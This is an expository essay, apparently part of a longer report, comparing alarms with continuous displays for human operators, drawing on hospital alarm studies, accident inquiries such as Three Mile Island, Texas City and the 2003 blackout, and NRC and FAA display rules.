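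### Alarm counts in process plants

Alarm counts need less interpretation than studies of how people monitor. In *User interfaces should empower operators* (Labs, 2005), a Honeywell scientist describes studies that the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium conducted among its members. For seven or eight hours a month, operators at several manufacturers received 100 or more alarms in ten minutes. That is at least one alarm every six seconds on average, or at least ten times the rate that exida gives as an example of a flood.

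It is unclear whether each hour was that busy throughout. The operators received at least 800 alarms in those eight hours if each hour contained one such burst, and at least 4,800 if every ten minutes was that busy. Either way, these hours make up only about 1% of the month, so a monthly average would not reveal them. The figure comes from "several" members of an industry group, so it doesn't show how common such hours are elsewhere.

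Part of the cause is that alarms are very easy to add. Ian Nimmo, a consultant whom Labs interviewed, says that a modern control system offers more than 7,000 alarms, most of which engineers can create in software without installing another sensor. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, describes the same tendency in nuclear control rooms that combine digital and conventional equipment, but adds that digital systems are also much better at filtering alarms. Operators also have more equipment to control. Labs reports that an operator typically controlled 30 to 60 valves in the 1970s and about 175 by 2005.

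### Alarm counts in hospitals

In intensive care, the load is more constant. Koomen, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude*, sampled alarms in adult units at two Dutch hospitals and counted 100 to 120 per nurse in an eight-hour shift, or about one every four minutes. The count includes only alarms from vital-sign monitors, not those from ventilators, infusion pumps and other machines.

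Koomen and colleagues also cite a study by Drew and others (2014), in which monitors at 77 intensive-care beds in an American hospital recorded 2,558,760 alarms in one month. That is more than 1,000 per bed per day, or about one every 80 seconds. The number of alarms nurses heard may differ, and the figure is not directly comparable with the Dutch count per nurse.

Koomen and colleagues, citing research in a children's hospital, report that 90% of alarms need no action. If the same were true of the Dutch units, a nurse would get 10 to 12 alarms a shift that needed action and about 100 that didn't.

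Watson, Russell and Sanderson (2000), in *Ecological Interface Design for Anaesthesia Monitoring*, recorded how anaesthetists responded to each alarm during 42 operations over two weeks at the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Of the 1,358 alarm sounds, only 46 (3.4%) led the anaesthetist to make an adjustment to change the patient's state.

This figure makes the alarms look worse than they were. Almost two thirds of the sounds were repeats of an earlier alarm. The values crossed their limits 481 times, and anaesthetists acted on about one crossing in ten. Watson and colleagues counted only active adjustments as responses, so an anaesthetist who checked the monitor and sensibly decided to wait counted as not responding. One anaesthetist told them that the patient's blood pressure was already falling, but that the alarm would sound again because the drug needed time to work.

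The response rate also varied with the stage of the operation. Anaesthetists acted on 16% of crossings while putting patients to sleep and 12.5% during the main part of the operation, but on only one of 124 while patients were waking up. Staff disconnect the sensors as patients wake, and each disconnection sets off an alarm. An alarm system that accounted for the stage could suppress many of these, just as the Brazilian plant's could have accounted for the reactor being off. Watson and colleagues warn that suppressing alarms this way risks missing real problems.

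People who get too many alarms turn them off. In ten episodes, somebody had silenced the alarms on the main monitor for long stretches of an operation. One anaesthetist said that the surgeon's electrical cutting tool kept setting off the heart-monitor alarm, but that silencing it might mean missing an important alarm.

In one of the operations, a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and breathing all began to fall rapidly. The anaesthetist had already noticed the trend and was searching the monitor for information, with a finger ready to silence the alarms before they sounded. When he then turned to the patient, other devices reached their limits and flashed, but he missed these alarms because he had silenced them. The continuous display had let him notice the decline before any alarm sounded, but he needed audible alarms once he was busy with the patient and no longer looking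 at the display.

### Fifteen minutes in a shift

Intensive care staff look at the patient monitor for 3% of their working time, or just under 15 minutes in eight hours, according to an earlier finding cited in *The Visual Patient Avatar ICU Facilitates Information Transfer of Written Information* (Viautour, Naegeli and colleagues, 2023). Viautour and colleagues belong to the Zurich group that developed the avatar display, and they use the figure to argue for displays that people can read faster.

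The 3% figure doesn't show how the looks are spread over the shift, so it doesn't prove that nobody watches a continuous display. If each look lasts one or two seconds, as it usually does for anaesthetists, 15 minutes is enough for one or two looks every minute, which would be ample for catching a slow drift. The same 15 minutes could also consist of a few long looks at the start of the shift and when a patient arrives, with hours between them. Researchers would have to measure the longest gaps between looks to tell which pattern occurs, and those gaps matter more for safety than the total.

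### What would happen with fewer alarms

Anaesthetists can already hear a patient's oxygen level in the pitch of the oximeter's beeps, and Watson and colleagues proposed a similar continuous sound for breathing. To estimate the effect of this design, they removed the oximeter and breathing alarms from their records. The number of alarm sounds fell to 53% of the original, and the number of limit crossings that set off an alarm fell to 37%. The removed alarms included ten that they had classed as useful, seven of which had led to a response.

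They did not recommend removing the alarms, and they warned that anaesthetists might monitor quite differently without them. Their records show that people ignored most alarms, but not why. An anaesthetist who ignores an oximeter alarm may have heard the pitch fall a minute earlier, in which case the alarm adds nothing. Another may pay less attention to the pitch because the alarm is a backup, and would need time to change that habit if it were removed. An observer could not tell these cases apart without a trial in which some anaesthetists work without the alarm.

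Koomen and colleagues propose a larger change, a tenfold cut in intensive-care alarms. Their paper describes a plan and has no results from a unit that has carried it out. At present, devices raise alarms independently, so if a ventilator tube comes off, the ventilator and the patient monitor each produce a series of alarms. Under the proposal, all devices would send their signals to a network, which would give one alarm for the disconnection and raise others only if the patient got worse. The end of a paracetamol infusion would produce a silent notice instead of a sound.

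This would require manufacturers to adopt common communication standards and clinicians to agree on which events take priority. Alarm limits would have to change with each patient's condition, because a value that is alarming in one patient may be normal in another. Regulations would also have to change, since Koomen and colleagues say that European standards require an infusion pump to sound its own alarm at the bedside, at 45 decibels or more, for a minute.

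The targeted tenfold cut would leave the Dutch nurses with 10 to 12 alarms a shift, which is the number that would need action if the 90% figure for unnecessary alarms applied to them. So the network would have to filter out nearly every unnecessary alarm and almost no necessary ones. Koomen and colleagues also want to hide normal values until they cross a limit. This would give staff less to watch, but it would remove the readings that anaesthetists in Adelaide used to spot trends before the alarms sounded. Several of the authors have received fees from makers of medical devices.

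### Trials on hospital wards

On general wards, nurses measure most patients' vital signs every few hours, with neither a continuous display nor an alarm in between. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (Syan, Joshi et al., 2025) cites evidence that 59% of patients whose heart or breathing stops have at least one abnormal vital sign in the four hours before. If a patient's breathing becomes abnormal two hours beforehand, nurses who check every six hours have a one in three chance of checking during those two hours.

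Wearable sensors could fill the gap, and randomised trials have begun to test whether they do. Syan and colleagues cite a review that pooled earlier trials. Its odds ratios, where a figure below 1 favours continuous monitoring, were 0.95 for deaths in hospital, 0.71 for major complications and 0.82 for transfers to a higher level of care, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Continuously monitored patients went home about two days earlier on average. Syan and colleagues note that the trials used different sensors and alarm limits, and that the review did not take into account who saw the data or what they were supposed to do about it. A weak result could therefore mean that the sensors did not help or that nobody responded to the data.

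WARD-AMS tries to measure how staff respond. It enrolled 200 patients on two surgical wards at West Middlesex University Hospital in London. Every patient wears a wrist sensor for oxygen and pulse and a chest sensor for breathing rate, and nurses continue their usual checks every four to six hours. For a random half of the patients, the alerting group, readings appear on a dashboard at the nursing station, and alarms sound there and at the bedside. The nurse in charge, who sits next to the dashboard, logs each alarm and passes it on to the bedside nurse. For the other half, the sensors still record, but staff don't see the readings or hear alarms.

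Because all patients wear the sensors, the researchers know when deterioration began in both groups, which an ordinary observational study cannot establish for patients without monitoring. They measure the time from when a reading crosses an alarm limit to the first recorded response, such as a call to the emergency team, a transfer to intensive care, certain new treatments, or a nurse's acknowledgement of the alarm. In an earlier pilot, responses took 154 minutes on average, and the trial is designed to detect a reduction to 60. Recruitment finished by December 2025, and the team planned to submit the results by mid-2026.

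The design gives the alerting group an advantage on this measure. The measured time ends when its nurses acknowledge an alarm, but nurses in the other group have no alarm to acknowledge and must start a treatment or call for help. A shorter time in the alerting group could therefore mean only that its nurses acknowledged alarms promptly. The trial also records the times to treatment and to emergency calls separately, which will be better evidence of whether patients benefited.

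The trial cannot show how much of any benefit comes from the dashboard and how much from the alarms, since the alerting group has both. Its main measure also covers only patients who trigger an alarm, so it leaves out the dashboard's most likely contribution, which is prompting treatment early enough to prevent one. The alarm limits are wide to avoid unnecessary alarms. For oxygen, the level has to stay below 85% for 90 seconds or fall below 80%. Suppose a patient's oxygen slides from 96% to 88% over an afternoon, and a nurse notices this on the dashboard and starts treatment that restores it. No alarm sounds, so the patient does not enter the main analysis.

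A third group, whose staff had the dashboard without the alarms, would separate the two effects, but the trial would need many more patients. In the pilot, only about 15% of patients set off an alarm, so the 200 in WARD-AMS may provide as few as 30 for the main comparison, or about 15 in each group.

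## What accident investigations found

Most of the evidence about serious faults comes from official inquiries. Between 1979 and 2008, displays or alarms failed the people supervising a nuclear reactor, two refineries, an electricity network and an airliner. The inquiries found four kinds of failure: too many alarms, no alarm, a false status display, and accurate readings that nobody put together. Most of these accidents involved more than one.

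### A light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce it, as it should, but did not close when the pressure fell. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

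Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. But the operators had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, at a set level, and they feared the system was filling up. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission says the pumps would have prevented this damage at full flow, even with the valve stuck open.

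The water level in the pressurizer can rise while the reactor is losing water, because steam forming elsewhere pushes water into the pressurizer. The operators were closely watching a continuous display, and it led them to do the wrong thing.

The remedy for a false status is to measure the result of a command. In the tank example, a light for the inlet valve could show the command to close, the valve's position or the flow through the pipe. If the valve sticks open, only the light showing the command is wrong. If the valve closes but leaks, only the flow reading shows the leak. Every extra sensor can fail, so the safest display shows the command and the measured result side by side, where an operator can see when they disagree.

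Operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales also had false information about a valve before an explosion there on 24 July 1994. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid builds up behind a shut valve, and an operator who believes the valve is open will look for the cause elsewhere.

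A false status is a problem for both designs. It misleads a person who checks the screen, and an alarm that uses the same signal will stay silent.

### More alarms than anyone could use

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Even spread over ten minutes, those alarms would have come at ten times the rate exida gives as an example of a flood. A printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point. The President's Commission found that the firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem.

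The alarms were useful at first. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the operators responded quickly to the shutdown of the turbine and the reactor, as their training required. Later alarms were much less useful for finding out why the plant was not recovering.

A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that, even before the accident, the panel had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. An alarm that is always lit gives no new information and makes a new alarm harder to spot. The case for alarm-based displays assumes that operators can take a dark panel as a sign that all is well, which they could not do here.

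HSE found that operators at Milford Haven responded less effectively to the emergency because there were too many alarms. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The number of alarms may have contributed to that decision, since an operator dealing with alarms one at a time has little chance to judge the state of the whole plant.

One remedy is to suppress alarms that do not apply to the plant's current state, group the alarms that follow from a fault under its cause, and rank those that remain. In Brookhaven's simulator experiment, removing nuisance and redundant alarms cut the total to about a quarter. The same reduction at Three Mile Island would still have left at least 25 alarms in a few minutes, which is a flood by exida's example.

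An alarm filter also depends on accurate information. If it receives a false signal that the relief valve is closed, it may suppress the alarm that would have revealed the leak. Operators therefore need another way to follow events when alarms arrive too fast, most obviously an overview display. HSE found that the screens at Milford Haven did not give operators the process overview they needed.

### True readings that nobody put together

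An overview has to show what readings mean in combination, as well as the readings themselves. The control room at Three Mile Island showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but the President's Commission found that nothing there directly indicated that the two together meant the water was turning into steam.

Suppose the water is at 300 °C and 150 bar. Water boils at about 342 °C at that pressure, so it stays liquid. If the pressure falls to 70 bar, the boiling point drops to about 286 °C, and the water turns to steam without getting any hotter. An operator with accurate temperature and pressure gauges would still have to remember the boiling points or look them up. A display could instead show the boiling point minus the water temperature, which would fall from 42 degrees to minus 14. US regulators took up the idea of such summary displays after the accident.

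Other accurate indicators in the same control room didn't help either. Two lights showed that valves were closed on the emergency feedwater lines, which supply the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed.

The danger of not combining readings was clearest at BP's refinery in Texas City, where explosions and fires on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how workers overfilled a tall processing tower while starting up a unit. Relief valves opened, and flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack and caught fire.

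Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* gives the timeline from BP's own inquiry. The night shift left the level reading at the base of the tower at 100%. At 9:52 the day operator began adding more liquid at 20,000 barrels a day. At 12:41 someone opened the valve that releases the heavier product, and the first outflow registered at 1:00. The explosion followed at 1:20.

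At 1:04, according to the CSB, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower, or 78% on the level transmitter. The real level was 158 feet, twenty times as high. Liquid had completely submerged the transmitter, so its reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its level. Density falls as liquid heats up, so the reading could fall while the tower filled. A graph, the most useful display for a slow drift, would have made this worse by showing the level falling from 100% to 78%.

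Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have revealed the problem. If the feed rate was constant at 20,000 barrels a day, about 2,600 barrels entered the tower between 9:52 and 1:00, and none of the heavier product left. Unless the liquid was leaving by another route, it was still in the tower. But the operator's screen showed the flow of product out of the unit without showing the flow of liquid into it.

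After one hour, more than two hours before the explosion, a running total would have shown about 830 barrels in and none out. The operator might still have dismissed it, because a tower has to fill partly during a start-up, and CSB found that this one had a history of start-ups with high liquid levels. The display would therefore need to mark how much liquid the tower should hold at each stage.

The remedy in both accidents is to show related values together and have the computer do the arithmetic, which is the principle of ecological interface design. Texas City is strong evidence that an overview should include the flows, and that an overview relying on only one level sensor should not be trusted.

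### Alarms that did not sound

The redundant high-level alarm on the tower at Texas City did not sound. CSB concluded that workers should not have started the unit, because the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. Another high-level alarm, on the drum below the vent stack, used a float. Investigators found that the float had corroded and had a hole in it, which can let a float fill with liquid and stop rising. The tower was already in high-level alarm when the night shift ended, so that alarm could not warn the next shift if the level rose further.

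At Texas City, people could have known about the faulty instruments before the start-up. In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, did not know that their alarms had stopped. The company used a program that alerted operators to events on the network with visible and audible signals, as IT World Canada explains. That afternoon the program failed without any sign, and three high-voltage lines then went out of service after touching trees.

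A joint US and Canadian task force found that the operators did not know the lines had been lost and so "took no action" that might have contained the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. EE Power's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergys Fault* reports that losing another line, Sammis-Star, then cut a main route for power into northern Ohio and overloaded the lines around it. The failures spread until 50 million people had lost power. The task force's final report lists the "silent failure" of the alarm function as one of the direct causes, according to The Register (2004).

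FirstEnergy's staff did have other information. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes an operator who was worried about low voltages as early as 13:13 and asked for help raising them. This did not lead anyone to discover the lost lines later that afternoon. A map board of the kind Su and Yurcik describe could have shown the lines going out one by one, as long as its lights did not depend on the software that had failed.

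The blackout is the clearest case against relying on alarms alone. When no alarms appeared, the operators could not tell from the alarm screen whether the network was normal or the alarm program had failed, and they assumed the network was normal.

The crew of Spanair flight 5022 had both an alarm and a continuous display for the mistake they made. On 20 August 2008, the pilots gave up their first attempt to leave Madrid because an outside air temperature probe was reading far too high. Lacagnina (2012) reports that they taxied out again after an hour's delay, skipped critical checklist items and did not extend the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft stalled immediately after take-off, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

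*Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), by Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), describes a crew that began take-off with the flaps in the wrong position. A warning should have sounded but did not, and the commission could not reliably establish why. The crew also had lights and instruments that showed the position of the flaps and slats. They failed to check these after starting the engines, skipped a second check while taxiing, and did not verify the actual position in a final visual check just before take-off.

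The three checks probably did not fail independently, because the interruption had disturbed the crew's whole routine. CIAIAC cites the pilots' poor coordination during such interruptions as a contributing factor.

Stall warnings came on after take-off, but the crew did not recognise what they meant. According to The Independent's *Madrid crash jet flaps 'not set for take off'*, the aircraft rose only 40 feet, so the pilots had very little time to work it out. The take-off warning, which did not sound, would have alerted them on the runway, when they might still have been able to stop. This accident counts against assuming that all is well because no alarm has sounded, and equally against assuming that people will read a display because it is in front of them.

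### The case for a heartbeat

The remedy for silent failure is a heartbeat, a regular visible signal that the monitoring still works. FirstEnergy's screen could have shown the time of the last event that the alarm program processed. Real events might be far apart on a quiet day, so the system would have to generate a harmless test event, say once a minute. If the time on the screen was twenty minutes old, an operator would know that the absence of alarms was no evidence that the grid was normal.

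The test event has to follow the same path as a real alarm, from the sensor to the light or loudspeaker. A clock that runs on the display's own computer will keep ticking after the alarm program has stopped, so people will wrongly believe the alarms still work.

How often the test runs also matters. Suppose an alarm system fails silently once every M days on average, and a test every T days finds the failure. The failure can happen at any time between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2 days on average. If T is much shorter than M, the chance that the alarm is secretly dead at a random moment is about

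T / (2M)

If an alarm fails on average once in 1,000 days and is tested monthly, the chance that it has failed without the operators knowing is 1 in 67 at any given moment. Daily tests reduce that chance to 1 in 2,000, and tests every minute reduce it to about 1 in 2.9 million. With tests that frequent, repair time accounts for far more of the alarm's downtime. If each repair takes an hour, the alarm is under repair 1/24,000 of the time, but the operators know this and can watch the display more closely until the alarm works again.

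Airlines had faced this question before the Spanair accident. In 1987 another MD-82 crashed at Detroit after its crew did not extend the flaps and slats, and its warning system also did not sound, FlightGlobal reports. The manufacturer then recommended testing the take-off warning before every flight. The Independent reports that Spanair's policy was to test it before the first flight of the day and only in some cases during stopovers. The Spanair aircraft left Barcelona at 08:55 and crashed at 14:24 that day, so a test before the day's first flight would have been more than five hours old.

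Another test might not have prevented the accident, because the warning could have failed after the test. But the probe's heater should be off on the ground, so the high temperature reading may have been a symptom of the same fault. CIAIAC examined a relay in the aircraft's ground-sensing circuits because it linked the heater and the take-off warning. If that relay had already failed, the reading displayed in the cockpit an hour before the crash was evidence that the warning system was not working, but neither the crew nor the mechanics recognised it. A heartbeat avoids this problem because it indicates only whether the system is working.

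After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent operators of this family of aircraft an alert, *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures (SOP)*, on the procedures for making sure the take-off warning works. A test before each flight is a slow heartbeat that the crew must carry out. The Spanair crew skipped other checks when they were interrupted, so they might have skipped this one too. An automatic test does not rely on the crew to run it, but people may stop looking at its signal. A separate alarm that sounds when the heartbeat stops would deal with that, and is an example of Bainbridge's "alarms on alarms".

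A heartbeat would not have helped with the level reading at Texas City, because the transmitter was still sending a signal.

### Which design each accident counts against

| Accident | What operators could see | What the alarms did | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A light for the command to the valve; pressure and temperature as separate values | More than 100 in the first few minutes | Unfiltered alarms, and continuous displays of unprocessed values |
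| Milford Haven, 1994 | A shut valve shown as open; no adequate overview | Too many in the emergency | Alarms without an overview |
| Texas City, 2005 | A level one-twentieth of the real one; outflow without inflow | One already on overnight; another silent | A continuous display that depends on one sensor, and alarms that nobody has tested |
| Blackout, 2003 | Low voltages, which one operator noticed | Stopped without notice | Alarms only |
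| Spanair 5022, 2008 | Correct flap and slat instruments, not checked | Take-off warning silent | Either design without a reliable backup |

The blackout is the only one of the five accidents in which the main weakness was relying on alarms alone. In the other four, operators had continuous displays that were false, incomplete or unread. Alarms also failed or overwhelmed the operators in all five, so the accidents do not show that alarms are the safer choice. They support using both displays and alarms, with separate sensors so that one fault cannot disable both.

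### What the inquiries leave out

Inquiries examine only the cases in which the defences failed, so counting accident reports can make the safer design look worse. Suppose operators catch 990 of 1,000 dangerous faults at plants with an overview display, and 900 of 1,000 at plants without one. There would be ten accident reports from plants with overviews, all describing cases in which the overview failed, and 100 from plants without. If plants with overviews were twenty times as common and had twenty times as many faults, there would be 200 reports from them and still 100 from the others, even though operators with overviews caught a larger share of the faults.

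The President's Commission had one figure for comparison, the more than 400 reactor-years that US nuclear plants had run in total. An earlier safety study implied that an accident like Three Mile Island was to be expected in that time. But the figure does not show how many faults crews caught early.

Hindsight also makes the important signal look more obvious than it was. A reader of the inquiry knows which light was misleading, but the operators had to find it among hundreds of indicators while more than 100 alarms went off. Investigators also had better information. At Three Mile Island, they could reconstruct the accident using a large amount of data from a recorder installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed, while the operators had a printer that was running late and losing information.

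A near miss can show how much the outcome depended on circumstances other than the display. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. But the reactor was at only 9% power, and after about 20 minutes the operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve. There were no serious consequences. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the core might have been damaged at full power, but operators at other plants did not receive the warning.

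Inquiries also cannot establish how much of the harm a better display would have prevented. The President's Commission blamed the operators' poor training and confusing procedures as well as the control room, although it thought a few inexpensive improvements to the room would have helped significantly. According to CSB, all the deaths at Texas City occurred in or around trailers that stood too close to the unit. Moving the trailers might therefore have prevented every death, even if the tower had still overflowed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American grid's reliability organisation, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause of the blackout and holds people and organisations responsible for their decisions. That is reasonable, but those decisions include whether to install a heartbeat.

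Aviation comes closest to recording what went right, because it collects reports of incidents as well as accidents. CIAIAC reviewed crews' reports to NASA of aircraft incorrectly set for take-off, along with earlier faults found in pre-flight tests of the take-off warning. These tests caught the faults before anyone needed the alarm. But crews do not report every incident, and if the warning sounds during a take-off and the pilots extend the flaps, there may be no record of it.

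## What regulators and professions require

After an accident, regulators and professions have to turn the inquiry's findings into rules about what stays on the screen and what may sound an alarm. Nuclear power, aviation, the process industries and software operations all combine alarms with another view of the system, but they differ widely in how many values they keep permanently in view. Few of their rules come with evidence that the chosen design works better than another.

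### Five functions in a nuclear control room

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required a safety parameter display at every operating reactor. The display described in NRC (1984) is close to the operators and continuously shows information they can use to judge whether the plant is safe. According to the NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)*, part of the plan its staff follow when reviewing a plant, the display also runs during normal operation, but its main purpose is to help operators decide in abnormal and emergency conditions whether they must act to protect the core.

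The display covers the functions the plant must always perform rather than its equipment, because a pump can fail harmlessly if another keeps the core cool. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these displays, IEC (1988), lists five functions for the most common types of reactor: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping the cooling system intact, keeping the containment building intact, and controlling radioactivity.

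Several measurements describe each function. The examples in the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700) add up to about twenty different values for a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. One of them is how far the cooling water is below its boiling point, which the operators there had to work out for themselves. Twenty values are very few for a nuclear plant. For comparison, the simulator in Brookhaven's experiment had about 1,400 alarms.

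Many of the same values appear in Regulatory Guide 1.97, which covers the instruments that operators need after an accident. The guide sorts the values into five types. Operators use type A values to know when to take planned manual actions, and type B values to see whether the safety functions are being achieved. The other three types cover damage to the barriers that contain radioactivity, the operation of individual safety systems, and radioactive releases. The NRC describes the values on the safety display as essentially the same as type B, and stresses that instruments must measure them across their full expected range. The level transmitter at Texas City was useless because the liquid had risen far above its range.

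NUREG-0700 calls some displays "spatially dedicated, continuously visible", meaning that they stay in the same place and operators never have to call them up. A tile on the wall meets both conditions. A page that always opens in the same corner meets only the first, because operators have to open it. A scrolling alarm list is always on the screen, but it fails the first condition because each alarm moves as new ones arrive.

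The NRC accepts an always-visible safety display with only one status indication for each function, provided that operators can quickly open the details and that the system alerts them to significant changes. Five lamps that each show green, yellow or red could therefore meet the guideline on continuous display. Like the patient avatar, such lamps may give no earlier warning than an alarm. Other guidelines call for graphs of how the values are changing.

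The federal regulation that requires the display combines three of the designs in this debate: a minimum set of values that define the plant's safety, a full range of values and trends on demand, and a signal when the process approaches or exceeds its limits.

### Dark boards and overviews

The NRC recommends a "darkboard" for alarms, meaning that at full power the only active alarms should be for conditions that are outside the expected range and need the operator's attention or action. The NRC acknowledges that some plants may find this hard to achieve completely. Messages that only report the state of equipment generally belong on other displays, because operators would otherwise have to read each one to find out whether it mattered.

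The NRC suggests an alarm based on how fast a value is changing, or on how soon it will reach the limit at its present rate, if an early limit would cause too many nuisance alarms and a later one would leave too little time. Suppose again that a value climbs from 50 by one point a minute, with an alarm limit at 80 and harm at 100. An alarm that sounds when the value is 15 minutes from reaching 80 would go off at 65, leaving 35 minutes before harm instead of 20. But it would also go off if a harmless fluctuation briefly raised the value from 50 at two points a minute.

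NUREG-0700 also covers silent failure. Older control rooms have a test button that lights all the alarm lamps. Pressing it reveals burnt-out bulbs but not faults in the signal-processing electronics, and bulb failures can go unnoticed between tests. The NRC warned plants about unrecognised alarm failures in 1993, ten years before the blackout in Ohio. Its guidelines say that newer systems should alert operators promptly when alarms stop working, and that the safety display should mark each value as valid, invalid or unchecked.

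The NRC recommends an overview display when operators have to combine information from many places, when time is short, or when they would benefit from rapid access to the plant's status. It advises designers to leave the overview out if operators already have adequate access and the display would distract them.

According to this guidance, a good overview shows small changes that have not yet reached an alarm limit, and how fast they are happening. It should help operators follow up an alarm, check a hunch, or notice a problem while looking for something else. These correspond to Stanton's three ways of discovering a fault.

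A manufacturer's patent, *Advanced nuclear plant control room complex* by Scarola, Jamison and colleagues, describes a large board that shows the plant's main functions with a few symbols and arrows for rising or falling values. The designers wanted to restore the "feel" of the plant that operators lose when they see information one page at a time. An operator busy with one system could still see the board from anywhere in the room. The patent explains the designers' reasoning, but it isn't evidence that crews with such a board catch more faults.

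### Requiring a display is easier than getting a good one

NRC staff later checked how well plants had carried out the requirement. *Task I.D*, an NRC history of the control-room changes after Three Mile Island, reports that a large percentage of the designs at 57 reactor units did not satisfy it. *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989) describes designs the staff accepted and features they rejected. Many plants therefore had a safety display that fell short of the rule for a decade after the accident, so comparing plants before and after the rule would not be a fair test of the idea.

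The NRC also had little evidence for estimating the benefits of related improvements. One proposal would have shown operators which safety systems were switched off or out of service. The analysts assumed that this would reduce operator error by about 2% on average, but accepted that it might make no noticeable difference at some plants. They calculated from this assumption that the proposal would reduce total radiation exposure by 12,000 person-rem. At a cost of $48.6 million, that came to about $4,000 per person-rem avoided. If error fell by only 1%, the cost per person-rem would roughly double.

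The NRC acknowledged that the result depended heavily on the assumed reduction in error, and closed the proposal without a new requirement. For a proposed standard on control-room design, it assumed a 3% reduction and called that figure very uncertain too. These were reasonable guesses for setting priorities, but it would be wrong to cite them as measured effects of better displays.

The NRC states that the criteria in its guidelines are not requirements, and that reviewers may accept a design that departs from them. It also acknowledges a gap in the evidence on alarms. It has no specific figure for how far a plant should cut the number of alarms, so it tells designers to test their system with operators in simulated upsets.

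### The dark cockpit and its permanent instruments

Airbus applies the dark-board idea to its cockpits. If a system is doing what it should, the light on its button stays off, as Flightradar24 explains. The light comes on if the system is faulty or is off when it should be on. A pilot can check a whole panel at a glance by looking for any light, whereas a Boeing pilot reads what the lights indicate. However, a button with a dead bulb looks the same as one whose system is working properly.

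But these panels surround instruments that always stay on. The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), an advisory circular on electronic cockpit displays, describes where they belong: attitude (the aircraft's pitch and bank) in the middle, airspeed to the left, altitude to the right and direction below. A pilot flying by hand continually corrects these values and could not do so from alarms. A pilot who takes over from the autopilot needs them within seconds.

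A permanent display and an alarm can work together on the same value, as they do for airspeed. The FAA describes approved displays that change the colour of a marking beside the speed scale as the aircraft approaches a stall. If the stall speed is 100 knots, the marking might be white below 130, amber below 120 and red below 110. The pilot can see the remaining margin at a glance. These markings supplement other alerts, such as a device that shakes the control column.

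Engines produce more readings than pilots can usefully watch. The FAA recommends that the readings needed to set and monitor thrust stay continuously in the pilots' main field of view, unless the manufacturer can show that this is unnecessary. The FAA has addressed what can leave the screen since at least 1987, when the first version of its circular on electronic displays in airliners, *AC 25-11*, included a section on full-time and part-time displays.

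Under the current version, a manufacturer that wants to show a required value only part of the time should demonstrate that the result is as usable and functional as a full-time display. The conditions are these:

- Safe flight does not require the value continuously in all normal phases.
- The value appears automatically in the phases that need it, when it is abnormal, and when it would help during a failure.
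- The crew can call it up without disturbing other required information.
- If it fails to appear when needed, the consequences stay within the limits that safety regulations set.
- Its appearance does not clutter the screen, even when several values appear at once.
- An alert accompanies it if the crew might otherwise not notice that it has appeared.

An alarm-only display would meet part of the second condition, because it would show the value when it was abnormal. It would fail the third condition, and it might fail the fourth if a silent fault could keep a vital value off the screen.

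A value can lose its full-time display when other systems take over the display's uses, as happened with N2, the speed of one of the rotors in a jet engine. Airliners used to have a separate N2 dial that was always on. Pilots used it to start the engine, sometimes to set power, to keep the rotor within safe limits and to notice when the engine was wearing out. Then digital engine controls began to monitor and limit the rotor's speed, airlines introduced programmes to detect wear, and cockpit screens became able to show the value automatically when it was abnormal. The FAA concluded that a full-time dial was no longer needed because of these changes together, not because pilots seldom looked at it.

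### When a cockpit may interrupt its crew

In 2010, the FAA revised its alerting rule for the first time since 1977, when alerts were mostly separate coloured lights. The revised text, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sets three levels of urgency. A warning requires the crew to notice and respond immediately. A caution requires them to notice immediately but respond later. An advisory requires awareness and may need a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing.

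The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the guidance on this rule, says that a condition should not cause an alert if the crew does not need to know about it. The crew may not need an alert when a sensor fails if others can replace it, but they do need one when the aircraft's only sensor fails. The guidance places advisories where the crew regularly scans for information, so even the alerting system depends partly on pilots looking without being prompted.

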